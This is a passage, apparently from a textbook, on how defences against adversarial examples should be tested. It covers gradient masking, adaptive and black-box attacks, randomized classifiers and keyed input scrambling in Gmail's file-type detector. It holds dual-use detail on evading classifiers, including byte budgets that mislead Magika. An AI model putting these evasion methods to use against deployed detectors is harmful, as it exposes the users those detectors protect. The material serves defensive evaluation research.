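Simulating attackers with different levels of knowledge can help designers find out which secrets are worth keeping. In the car experiments, a designer would do better to protect the model than the training data. In the wine example, the list of informative measurements mattered more than the architecture. These comparisons change one part of the attacker's knowledge and keep the attack method fixed, so they are fair as long as the method suits every level of knowledge.

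Biggio and Roli recommend white-box tests because they give an upper bound on the damage, but a weak attack can make that bound too low. The PDF detectors built on neural networks, for example, looked safe until the attacker changed his method. In the car experiments, CANdito lost 12 points on messages with random values to an attack that DeepFool computed on one of the predictors, and 9 points to the attack computed on CANdito itself. A designer who sees a transferred attack do more damage than a white-box one should suspect that the white-box attack was badly chosen.

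The simulations also can't show how common each kind of attacker is, because the researcher decides who takes part. They leave out attackers who make changes the researcher didn't allow, as spammers did when they moved from text to pictures. A detector that loses only 10 points to an attack built on a substitute model may lose far more to someone who has never trained a model but has noticed that the detector checks only text.

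## Defences tested by attackers who did not know of them

Many early tests of defences for neural networks used an attacker who, like Dalvi and colleagues' spammer, knew the original classifier completely but did not know that the designer had changed it. Researchers altered images until they fooled an undefended network, showed them to the same network with a defence added, and counted how many no longer fooled it.

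When a defence does well against an attacker who did not know of it, the defended network may be hard to fool, or the attacker may only have designed the attack for a different network. A designer who tested the adversary-aware toy filter only on a spammer who expects the plain filter would not find out how badly it does against a spammer who knows its rule.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an *adaptive attack* as one built after the designer has fully specified the defence. The attacker uses what he knows of the defence and is limited only by the stated conditions, such as how far he may change an image. An *adaptive evaluation* tests a defence with such attacks. If the designer then changes the defence, a test of the new version is valid only if the attacker has adapted to it.

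### Why assume that the attacker knows

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, make the case for adaptive evaluation. It rests on three premises.

A designer who calls a classifier robust claims that no attack within the stated limits will work. One successful attack disproves this, even after a hundred have failed, so a useful test uses the attacks most likely to succeed.

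An attacker who knows of the defence is more likely to succeed than one who does not, because he can do everything the other can and can also design an attack for that defence. A defence that stops the informed attacker therefore stops the uninformed one too, but the reverse does not follow.

The last premise is that a designer can't count on keeping the method secret. Security engineers call this *Kerckhoffs's principle*, after a writer on ciphers who stated it in 1883. Cryptographers publish their algorithms and hide only the key. Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to have secrets like a key, provided the designer can easily replace them if they leak and nobody can work them out by querying the system. The method of a defence meets neither condition well. Replacing it means inventing and training another one, and queries can reveal it, as when the toy spammer sends his unaltered message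 to the aware filter and sees it arrive.

Someone who runs a real filter can reply that attackers often don't know the defence, since the company may never publish its method and most spammers don't study filters closely. Carlini and colleagues accept that the purpose of a defence affects how to test it. A spam detector whose model outsiders can't reach needs a different test from the vision system of a self-driving car. For the car, it hardly matters what real attackers know, because the simulated attacker is used to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have only a 0.1% chance of revealing it. Even so, Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner included one in 2017 to show that some defences failed even against such an attacker, and they now ask others not to cite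 their paper to justify the practice.

In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) propose hiding which features are important to a classifier. They accept Kerckhoffs's principle but point out that a designer must also notice successful attacks and retrain the classifier. If a classifier accepts only a narrow range of inputs, successful attacks must copy legitimate inputs so closely that nobody can tell them apart. Hiding the important features makes the classifier easier to evade, but the attacks will then look different from legitimate inputs. This is a reason to keep some secrets, but not a reason to test only against attackers who don't know of the defence.

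The strength of the practical reply depends on how much the attacker would have to find out. Secrecy may last for years if he needs the exact parameters, but it may last less than a week if he only needs to know that a defence exists.

### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors of altered images. One was a network retrained with an extra label for altered images. On handwritten digits from MNIST, it caught 98.5% of the images that an unaware attacker had altered to fool the original network. An informed attacker ran the same attack on the retrained network and succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger on average.

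A third attacker knew what kind of detector was in use but had neither its parameters nor its exact training data. He trained his own copy on separate data and used it to compute his attack. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, as often as the same method did against an undefended network, with changes 4% larger. The unaware attacker had therefore failed because he did not know about the detector, and hiding its parameters added almost no protection.

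Unaware attackers are easy to catch because a particular attack method tends to change inputs in characteristic ways. One detector relied on the finding that altered digits differ from real ones in statistical components that contribute little to real digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the edges of the pictures. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the border pixels of a real digit are almost always zero, whereas the attack had changed pixels everywhere. An attacker who changes only the components that contribute more to real digits gets past the detector. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the difference was absent even when the attacker made no attempt to evade the detector.

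The most resistant of the ten detectors switched off random parts of the network and measured how much the network's answers varied. It caught 95% of the unaware attacker's images on CIFAR-10 and 75% on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack also did badly, with 60% of the images still detected, and if they had stopped there they would have reported a working defence. They then looked for images that would fool many random versions of the network at once, and 98% got through. On CIFAR-10 the changes had to be about five times as large as without the detector, though they were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner count this detector as the only one that they did not completely break.

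### Masked gradients

That first attempt failed because the attacker's search for a better image had no useful gradient to follow. Most informed attacks on neural networks use the gradient. A defence *masks* its gradients when they no longer point towards inputs that fool the classifier, although such inputs still exist nearby.

The linear classifier that flags an input when $4u+v>10$ shows how this happens. Suppose its designer adds a step that first rounds $u$ and $v$ to whole numbers. An input with $u=2.6$ and $v=0$ is rounded to 3 and 0, scores 12, and is flagged. A very small change to $u$ leaves the rounded value at 3, so the gradient is zero, and an attacker who relies on the gradient concludes that no change to the input will help. But if he lowers $u$ to 2.4, the score falls to 8 and the input passes.

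He can get round the rounding by keeping it when he computes the score and pretending, when he computes the gradient, that it does nothing. The gradient is then 4 for $u$ and 1 for $v$, which correctly tells him to lower $u$. In general, if a defence puts each input through a function $g$ before the network $f$, and $g$ changes the input only slightly, the attacker can use

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

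Athalye and colleagues call this *backward pass differentiable approximation*. They found two other common ways defences mask gradients. Some defences change the input or the network at random, so the gradient from one random draw misleads the attacker, who has to average over many draws. Others pass the input through such a long computation that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control, so the attacker rewrites the problem to avoid following the gradient through that computation.

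Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018. The designers had presented all nine as secure against white-box attackers. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one in part. The other two used forms of adversarial training, the worst-case training described earlier, and the attacks could not reduce their accuracy below what the designers had claimed.

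One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its designers' own white-box attack. The new attack cut this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training gives without the encoding. The network was trained against a weak attack and became resistant only to that attack.

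The designers' own results contained a clue. Images altered to fool a different network had cut the encoded network's accuracy to 67%, a larger drop than attackers with full access to the encoded network had caused.

### When a black-box attack beats a white-box one

Athalye and colleagues list this as one of five warning signs of masked gradients. The other four are:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
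- An attack that may change the image as much as it likes still sometimes fails.
- Random guessing finds images that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger limit on the changes doesn't produce more successes.

They warned that the list might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat it as a test that a defence could pass. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that a defence can show none of the five signs and still seem strong because its gradients are masked.

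*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes a black-box attack that does better. The attacker sees only the score that the classifier gives each label. He starts from a simple pattern of changes, then repeatedly picks a square at a random place in the image and changes the colours inside it. He keeps the change if it shrinks the correct label's lead over the next label, and otherwise discards it. The squares get smaller as the attack goes on. The attack uses no gradients, so masking them doesn't affect it.

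The table shows the accuracy of an adversarially trained MNIST network when attackers could change each image by a Euclidean distance of up to 2.5. The network had been trained to resist attacks that limited the change to each pixel instead. Each black-box attack could send up to 10,000 queries per image.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, 1 start | everything | 69.2% |
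| Projected gradient descent, 10 starts | everything | 51.3% |
| Projected gradient descent, 100 starts | everything | 36.0% |
| SignHunter | scores | 94.9% |
| SimBA | scores | 75.8% |
| Bandits | scores | 32.4% |
| Square Attack | scores | 2.4% |

A designer who ran the gradient attack once would have estimated the network's accuracy under attack at 69%, when it was at most 2.4%. The gradient attack does better with more starting points, which suggests that each run gets stuck near where it began. Two of the black-box attacks did worse than every white-box run, so knowing less about the network is not an advantage. The Square Attack benefited from not relying on misleading information.

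More knowledge can't hurt an attacker who uses it as well as possible. If $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of attacks open to a black-box attacker and $\mathcal{W}$ the set open to a white-box one, then $\mathcal{W}$ contains all of $\mathcal{B}$, because someone who has the whole model can always run it and look only at the scores. Therefore

$$\min_{a\in\mathcal{W}}\ \text{accuracy}(a)\ \le\ \min_{a\in\mathcal{B}}\ \text{accuracy}(a)$$

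Projected gradient descent is only one member of $\mathcal{W}$, and the inequality doesn't say that it beats every member of $\mathcal{B}$.

Where gradients are informative, white-box attacks usually do slightly better. On the same MNIST network, under the limit it was trained for, the best white-box attack reduced accuracy to 88.13%, and the Square Attack reduced it to 88.25%. Many researchers had spent years attacking that network, with no limit on computing time. But on TRADES, another standard network, the Square Attack reduced accuracy to 92.58%, below the white-box record of 93.33%.

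A careful tester therefore runs several attacks and counts an image as safe only if all of them fail on it. Athalye and colleagues recommend this instead of reporting the accuracy under the single best attack. If two attacks each fool the classifier on a different half of the images, accuracy is 50% under either attack alone but zero when both are counted. AutoAttack, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes as a popular benchmark, combines three gradient-based attacks with the Square Attack and needs no tuning.

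### Adaptive tests that were too weak

According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, designers tested almost none of their new defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and lowered the accuracy of every one using only known techniques. They contacted the designers, who all agreed that the attacks worked, except for one group that didn't reply.

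The table shows some of their results and some from 2018. The limit on how much the attacker could change an image varies between rows, so only the two accuracy figures within each row are comparable.

| Defence | Accuracy its designers reported | Accuracy under adaptive attack | Re-tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
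| PixelDefend, which restores images with a generative model | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | Tramèr and colleagues |

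Mixup inference blends each incoming image with other pictures and averages the network's predictions. Its designers reported 63.4% accuracy against an attacker who didn't know about the blending, compared with 42.5% for the same network without the defence. In their own adaptive test, accuracy was about 57%, but their attack only averaged the images produced by several complete attacks, each of which worked badly. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over the blended pictures at every step. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, which removed nearly all of the apparent 21-point gain over the undefended network.

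K-winners-take-all was designed to mask gradients. Each layer of the network keeps only its strongest signals, so tiny changes to an image make the score jump. Its designers tested it with attacks transferred from an independently trained copy, which they considered the strongest black-box method. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, since the best transferred attacks usually succeed less than half the time. They attacked the defence by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image, which smoothed out the jumps.

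An adaptive attack can also fail because it has the wrong objective. One defence gave each label its own detector, which had to approve any image that received that label. An attacker needs to fool only the detector for the wrong label he wants the image to receive. The designers' attack raised the scores of the detectors for every wrong label, which used up much of the change it could make to the image. Targeting a single detector reduced accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% in another. Tramèr and colleagues had expected this defence to hold, and conclude from all thirteen cases that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

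### Re-evaluations since 2024

The same pattern appeared in 2024 with *Ensemble everything everywhere*, a defence proposed by Fort and Lakshminarayanan that gives the network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. It did well under AutoAttack. Changes that make the network classify an image as a cat also look something like a cat, a property that researchers associate with robust networks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first tested the original attack on a version of the network that they had rebuilt so that every image had a nearby altered version that would fool it. The attack found such a version for only 60% of the images.

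They then strengthened the attack step by step. The percentages are accuracy on 100 test images from CIFAR-10 and from the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, computed on a version that combines the layers by a plain average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
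| Same, averaging over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more steps and a different objective | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The attack's largest single gain on CIFAR-10 came from replacing the layer-combining rule, which had been masking the gradients. Attacks need checking as well as defences, because in an earlier version of the paper a programming error let the attack change images by up to ten times the permitted amount. Fort found the error, and the corrected paper still reports that the defence fails.

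Another family of defences, *diffusion purifiers*, adds noise to an incoming image and then uses an image generator to remove it, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes too. Testing them takes a lot of computation because the generator runs for many steps and gives a different result each time. Attackers can defeat blurring and JPEG compression by computing gradients as if the defence left the image unchanged, but this fails against purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that purifiers noticeably alter even untouched images, so the approximate gradient does not match what they do.

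Estimates therefore vary widely. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack with approximate gradients had no effect, leaving a purifier's accuracy at 69%. A stronger attack left 14.1% by a worst-case measure, but it covered only 64 images and took two data-centre processors two days. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an earlier re-test with full gradients that measured about 46.84%, and agrees that previous tests had overestimated these defences. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) offers a way to compute exact gradients with less memory, which should make it harder to justify a weak test by the computing resources a stronger one needs.

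Adversarial training has survived re-testing better than any other defence without a mathematical guarantee. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that it becomes impractical for large models, protects poorly against kinds of change not included in training, and lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Even standard adaptive tests may miss some weaknesses. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) reports that an audit using probes, called canaries, during training reveals systematic weaknesses that the usual measurements overlook.

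Researchers in neighbouring fields have made the same mistake. Some defences are meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's private training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that attacks with simple adaptive changes recovered substantially more of that data than the fixed attacks used in earlier tests. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) reports that researchers have tested most safeguards for AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools) only against fixed attacks.

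Adaptive evaluation takes skilled work, and designers have little incentive to do it thoroughly on their own defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured whether language models could do it instead. The best agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research, while a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Models have become far more capable since those results in March 2025, so Tramèr and colleagues' view that nobody can automate this work may not hold for much longer.

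## Secrecy and randomness as defences

A designer who accepts Kerckhoffs's principle, and so assumes that attackers know how a defence works, can still keep some things from them:

- A *fixed secret* is a lasting property of the classifier, such as its weights, its threshold or the parts of a file that it reads.
- A *key* is a random value that the classifier applies to every input. The method is public, and the designer can choose a new key if the old one leaks.
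- A *random draw* is a choice that the classifier makes afresh for each input. The attacker may know the odds exactly, but he can't know the outcome before he sends the input.

Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to rely on secret keys and random draws, but warn that an attacker can recover some secrets that look like keys. Suppose a designer adds the same hidden list of numbers to every output of a network. An attacker who can predict the normal output for some input can subtract it from the actual output and recover the list. Carlini and colleagues accept a fresh random draw if its odds are public, because past draws reveal nothing about the next one.

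### A coin flip against two tricks

Suppose a spammer can disguise a message either by misspelling the suspicious words or by putting the text into a picture, and the filter has time to check each message for only one of these tricks. If it always checks for misspellings, a spammer who knows this sends pictures, and the filter catches nothing. If it flips a coin to choose which trick to check for in each message, it catches about half of his mail whichever trick he uses, even if he knows about the coin.

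A filter that checks each message for one of two tricks, chosen at random, catches the most spam when it chooses them with equal probability. If it checks for misspellings with probability $p$ and for the other trick otherwise, the spammer uses whichever trick it checks for less often. The filter then catches a share $\min(p,1-p)$ of his mail, which is largest when $p$ is one half. The filter also has to choose again for every message. If the designer chooses once and keeps the result, the choice is a fixed secret that the spammer can discover with one test message.

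More generally, suppose that an attacker knows the odds of a secret $s$ but not its value. His best chance of getting through with one attempt is

$$V=\max_{x'}\ \Pr_s\big[f_s\ \text{passes}\ x'\big]$$

where $f_s$ is the classifier that results from the secret $s$, and $x'$ ranges over the altered inputs he can afford to send. The coin holds $V$ to one half. If the spammer finds a third trick that neither check covers, $V$ is 1 and the coin is useless.

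Randomness doesn't improve the two-word filter, as long as the spammer can add a word with almost no effort. A random policy flags each kind of message with some probability, and the spammer sends the version least likely to be flagged. The designer could carry out the same policy by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and flagging every kind of message whose probability exceeds it. Each number gives a fixed rule, and the policy's error is the average of these rules' errors, so at least one of them does as well as the policy. The best fixed rule was to flag every message that contains "free", with an error of 0.15, so randomness can't improve on that. Randomness does help against the two tricks, because there the designer can't use the rule that checks for both.

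### Mixing two classifiers

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, showed that keeping a fixed filter secret gives little protection against an attacker who sees enough of its decisions. If the designer can efficiently learn to recognise spam with some type of classifier, the attacker can apply the same learning method to the filter's decisions. The attacker's task is easier, because some classifier of that type reproduces those decisions exactly, while perhaps none fits real mail perfectly. He can therefore imitate the filter as closely as he likes on mail like the mail he observed, though his copy may be wrong about unusual messages.

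The attacker does less well if the designer trains two classifiers and picks one at random for each message. Suppose the designer picks the first with probability $p$, and the two disagree on a share $\Delta$ of messages. An attacker who imitates the first classifier is wrong whenever the designer used the second and the two disagree. The best imitation by a single classifier therefore has an error of

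$$\Delta\,\min(p,\,1-p)$$

which is largest when the designer flips a fair coin. On email from the Enron archive, Vorobeychik and Li trained two classifiers on separate halves of the features and mixed them equally. The attacker's copies became less accurate, but the advantage faded as the designer used more training data, because the two classifiers became more alike.

Two accurate classifiers can't disagree much. If each misclassifies 2% of messages, they disagree on at most 4%, since one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. In Vorobeychik and Li's model of a targeted attack, the attacker builds a message that evades one classifier. The attack always succeeds if the designer uses that classifier, and succeeds with probability $1-\Delta$ if the designer uses the other, where $\Delta$ is the share of ordinary messages on which the two disagree. The designer's best choice is again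 to pick between them with a fair coin, however accurate each classifier is. The attacker then succeeds with probability $1-\Delta/2$, which is at least 98% in this example. Oddly, the model implies that a designer does better with worse classifiers. Vorobeychik and Li don't recommend this, and take it as a sign that a model with only targeted attacks is too narrow. Another limitation is that two classifiers may disagree far more, or far less, on messages built to fool one of them than on ordinary messages.

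For indiscriminate attacks, which affect a broad class of inputs without much regard to the classifier, they usually recommend using the more accurate classifier every time. If an attack ruins 30% of decisions whichever classifier the designer uses, randomness can't reduce that figure, and using the less accurate classifier half the time only adds errors to the other 70%. Randomness can help when the more accurate classifier is also easier to attack, because it can lead the attacker to target the other one.

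Vorobeychik and Li found that the best policy was nearly always to choose between the two classifiers with equal probability or not to randomise at all. This surprised them, because they had expected the odds to shift gradually towards the better classifier as its advantage grew. They suggest that ordinary spam is closer to an indiscriminate attack and that spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes to one chosen victim, is closer to a targeted one.

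### Random thresholds

Dritsoula and colleagues let the defender choose from all possible classifiers instead of two given ones. The defender observes someone who is an attacker with probability $p$ and otherwise an ordinary user. The attacker chooses a pattern of behaviour $v$, earns a reward $R(v)$ whether or not he is caught, and loses $c_d$ if he is. The defender loses the attacker's net gain, plus $c_{fa}$ for each false alarm. In most cases no pair of fixed strategies is stable, because each side could exploit the other's.

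At the equilibrium, the defender works out how much the observed behaviour would have earned an attacker and flags it if the amount exceeds a threshold drawn at random. If the possible rewards in increasing order are $r_1,r_2,\dots$, then over most of the range that the defender uses, the probability $\beta_i$ of setting the threshold at $r_i$ and the probability $\alpha_i$ that the attacker chooses a reward of $r_i$ are

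$$\beta_i=\frac{r_i-r_{i-1}}{c_d},\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{1-p}{p}\,\frac{c_{fa}}{c_d}\,P_N(r_i)$$

where $P_N(r_i)$ is the share of ordinary users whose behaviour would earn that reward.

In one example, an attacker can break into a server up to 100 times, earning 1 each time, but loses 120 if he is caught. The defender sets the detection threshold at random so that each extra break-in raises his chance of being caught by 1/120. The expected loss of 1 cancels the gain of 1, so he has no reason to prefer one level of activity to another. He also randomises, choosing among the most rewarding levels in proportion to how common each is among ordinary users. At each of these levels, the defender's expected gain from catching him equals the expected loss from false alarms, so the defender has no reason to prefer one threshold to another.

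The random threshold also protects a defender who has misjudged the attacker's strategy. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender's expected payoff is at least its equilibrium value whatever the attacker does. Dalvi and colleagues' adversary-aware filter has no such guarantee and can do very badly against spammers who don't behave as predicted.

The guarantee assumes that the attacker keeps his reward even if he is caught. This fits a malicious app that earns money before the app store removes it, but Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fit spam, because a blocked message earns nothing. The guarantee also requires a large enough penalty for being caught, $c_d$. As the reward grows relative to $c_d$, the attacker concentrates on the most rewarding behaviour, and eventually he attacks at full strength and accepts being caught.

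They also simulated the value of a secret feature. The defender first measures only how often someone accesses a valuable server, so the attacker limits his visits there but scans the rest of the network carelessly. When the defender secretly starts measuring the scanning too, the defender's payoff rises sharply, then falls once the attacker finds out and changes his behaviour. When both sides know about both measurements, the defender is still better off than with one, but most of the benefit is gone. A designer who pays for a new source of data because attackers don't know about it should therefore consider how long it will stay secret.

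### What randomness costs

If one classifier is less accurate than another, choosing between them at random gives lower ordinary accuracy than always using the better one. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, accepted this loss of accuracy for image classifiers. They proved that if the attacker faces even a small penalty for changing the input, the game between attacker and defender has no equilibrium in fixed strategies, and that for any fixed classifier some random mixture does better in the worst case. They then mixed an adversarially trained network with a second network trained on images altered to fool the first. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, ordinary accuracy was 88% for an undefended network, 83% after adversarial training and 80% for the mixture. Under attack, accuracy was 42% with adversarial training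 alone and 55% with the mixture.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the 13-point gain depended on the attack used to test it, which followed the gradient of the average loss over the two networks. When the networks' gradients point in different directions, the average can lead towards a change that fools neither. The paper introduced an attack that deals with the networks one at a time and keeps a change only if it doesn't raise the mixture's accuracy. Under this attack the mixture did worse than a single adversarially trained network, so the three-point loss in ordinary accuracy had brought no gain in robustness.

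Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when mixing two classifiers helps against an attacker who knows both. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be their error rates under the best attack on each. Let $P$ be the share of inputs for which the attacker can fool either one but has no single change that fools both. Mixing helps if and only if $P>|\eta_1-\eta_2|$. The fair coin is then the best mixture, with an error of

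$$\tfrac12\,(\eta_1+\eta_2-P)$$

The filter with two tricks is the ideal case. Each check alone misses everything and no trick beats both, so all three quantities are 1 and the error is one half. More typically, an attacker might be able to fool each of two networks on 50% of images. If he can fool either network, but not both at once, on 10% of images, the mixture's error is 45%. In practice this share, $P$, is small because attacks on one network tend to transfer to the other. The mixture's error is always at least half the larger of the two networks' error rates or the whole of the smaller one, whichever is lower.

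These results are consistent with the claim that randomness can help in principle. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, a 2021 paper, proves that approximate equilibria always exist when both sides may randomise. But the designer has to find classifiers with different weaknesses, which is hard. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's experiments, random mixtures trained by a new method were about as robust as the best fixed alternatives, and their main advantage was needing much less computation.

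### Attackers who try again

Randomness also helps anyone who can send the same input repeatedly. If the filter catches each copy of a message independently with probability $q$, it catches all $N$ copies with probability $q^N$. The coin that stops half of a spammer's messages lets at least one of three copies through with probability 7/8. A filter that catches each copy 99% of the time still lets at least one of 100 through with probability 63%. A fixed filter treats every copy the same way, so resending a message doesn't help the spammer.

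In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) compared random and fixed versions of randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. The fixed version used the same noise for every image. The random version was less accurate against repeated attack attempts in every setting they tried, including the 100 noisy copies that the defence's inventors used.

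Lucas and colleagues also tested how much the randomness contributed when the attacker didn't repeat the attack. The fixed version of smoothing was as robust as the random one once it voted over about five copies, and the fixed and random versions of a defence that restores images with an energy-based model performed almost identically. Under a gradient attack, a diffusion purifier kept 88% accuracy with random noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern, but alternating among three fixed patterns brought it back to 88%. They conclude that these defences work by averaging or cleaning up images, and that designers should avoid randomness where possible because it makes weak tests harder to spot.

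*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) supports the recommendation by proving that a robust random classifier can be turned into a fixed one that is almost as robust. The designer makes enough random choices in advance and, for every input, takes a majority vote over the resulting classifiers.

Fixed random choices stop an attacker from succeeding by repeating the same attempt, but they also give the attacker something permanent to learn. Making a new random choice for each attempt is most useful where the attacker loses something with each failure, such as an account. In Dritsoula and colleagues' model, the cost $c_d$ represents this loss.

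### Gmail's file-type classifier

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of secret on the system Gmail uses to check attachments. A quick check looks for known malware, and then a neural network called Magika identifies each file's type so that Gmail can pass it to a scanner for that type. Running every scanner on every file would be too slow. If Magika mistakes a PDF for something else, the wrong scanner examines it and may miss any malware in it. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, in three blocks from the beginning, middle and end. Its developers had published it and said they hadn't designed it to withstand attack.

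Nasr and colleagues sent samples through Gmail to confirm that Gmail was running the published version. A white-box attacker is usually an insider or someone who has stolen the parameters, but here anyone could download them.

The researchers tested attacks on 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 types that Magika recognised. Changing 5 bytes misled the model on 90% of the files, and fewer than three bytes were enough for more than half of them. In a separate test on seven common formats, where the altered files still had to work, the attack needed 13 bytes to reach 90%. With Gmail's permission, the researchers also sent a malicious PDF to a second account of their own, and it arrived. The PDF also had to get past Gmail's other checks, and the changes needed for that could make it harder for a recipient to open.

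The number of changed bytes is an imperfect measure of the attacker's effort, because people notice large changes to an image but don't normally look at the raw bytes of a file. Nasr and colleagues use this measure mainly to compare defences.

Nasr and colleagues then supposed that Google kept its version of the model private, but that the attacker had the published design and training code and could collect files like Google's. They gathered 20 million files to train the attacker's substitute models.

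| What Google keeps secret | What the attacker uses | Files misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | the model itself | 90% with 5 bytes changed |
| nothing, and the file must still work | the model itself | 90% with 13 bytes changed |
| the weights of a retrained model | one substitute | 35% with 10 bytes changed |
| which bytes the model reads | up to 4,096 substitutes | over 90% |
| a key that scrambles the bytes | 512 substitutes | 20% with 50 bytes changed |

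Retraining the same design from a different random starting point, or *seed*, gives a model with different weights. When an attack was computed on one substitute model with a different seed, changing 10 bytes fooled the target 35% of the time, so hiding the weights helped. But an attacker can train several substitutes and look for a change that fools them all. As the number of substitutes grew, the success rate approached that of an attack computed on the target itself.

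Changing the model's design had a similar effect. Attacks developed on a single published model transferred less well to a private model with a different design, though using substitute models of several designs regained some of the lost success. Nasr and colleagues say that even using several designs couldn't guarantee the attacker success against a defender with a lot of computing power.

Hiding which bytes the model reads worked better against an attacker who trained only one substitute model. Training many substitutes with different guesses about the byte positions raised the attacker's success rate above 90%. The attacker needed less computation if they also sent test files to the real model to narrow down the positions.

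Two further defences changed how the developers trained a model. Adversarial training made the private model resist changes of up to about as many bytes as its training had included, but beyond that attacks soon succeeded almost every time. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the training allowed for 10 changed bytes, and to below 90% when it allowed for 15. At Gmail's scale, even a small drop affects millions of users. The other defence, *similarity unpairing*, trains the public model so that its gradients point in different directions from the private model's. It reduced accuracy only slightly and hindered attackers who had only the public model, but they could again make up for this by training more substitutes in the same way.

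### The keyed transformation

The defence that held up best scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It borrows from AES, a standard encryption algorithm that mixes data with a key over several rounds. Full encryption would leave no patterns for the network to learn, so Nasr and colleagues use only one round on each 16-byte block. They report that one round did little harm to accuracy, which fell markedly when they added more. The attacker can still change a byte of the file, but can't predict the network's input without the key.

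In one test, an attacker who knew the method trained 512 substitute models with different keys and seeds, then looked for changes that fooled all of them. With 50 bytes changed, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed the defence in Gmail.

Other researchers had already used secret keys to defend image classifiers. The method in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) is public, but it uses a key to transform each image just before the image enters the network. If the key leaks, the designer replaces it by retraining the network with a new one. *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023) proposes giving every classifier its own key, so that an attacker who works out how to fool one classifier can't use the same altered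 images on the others.

Keys that scramble a network's input bytes are harder to replace than passwords. A network trained on bytes scrambled with one key won't work on bytes scrambled with another, so changing the key requires training a new network. This may be acceptable for a small model, but it only partly meets Carlini and colleagues' requirement that a secret be easy to replace.

Nasr and colleagues list several attacks that the key doesn't stop:

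- An attacker who obtains the key and the weights can attack the model directly.
- An attacker who queries the real model does better than one who relies on substitutes, because the key is the same for every query.
- A large number of changes can mislead the model even if they are random.

Fifty bytes is a small budget, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that a motivated attacker could change more, so the 20% figure isn't an upper limit on an attacker's success. They suggest that some of the misclassifications at large budgets are ordinary errors rather than successful transfer. They also suspect that the method suits this task unusually well, because file types differ so much that a network can still tell them apart after some scrambling. It might reduce accuracy more where the patterns are subtler.

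### Which secrets survived

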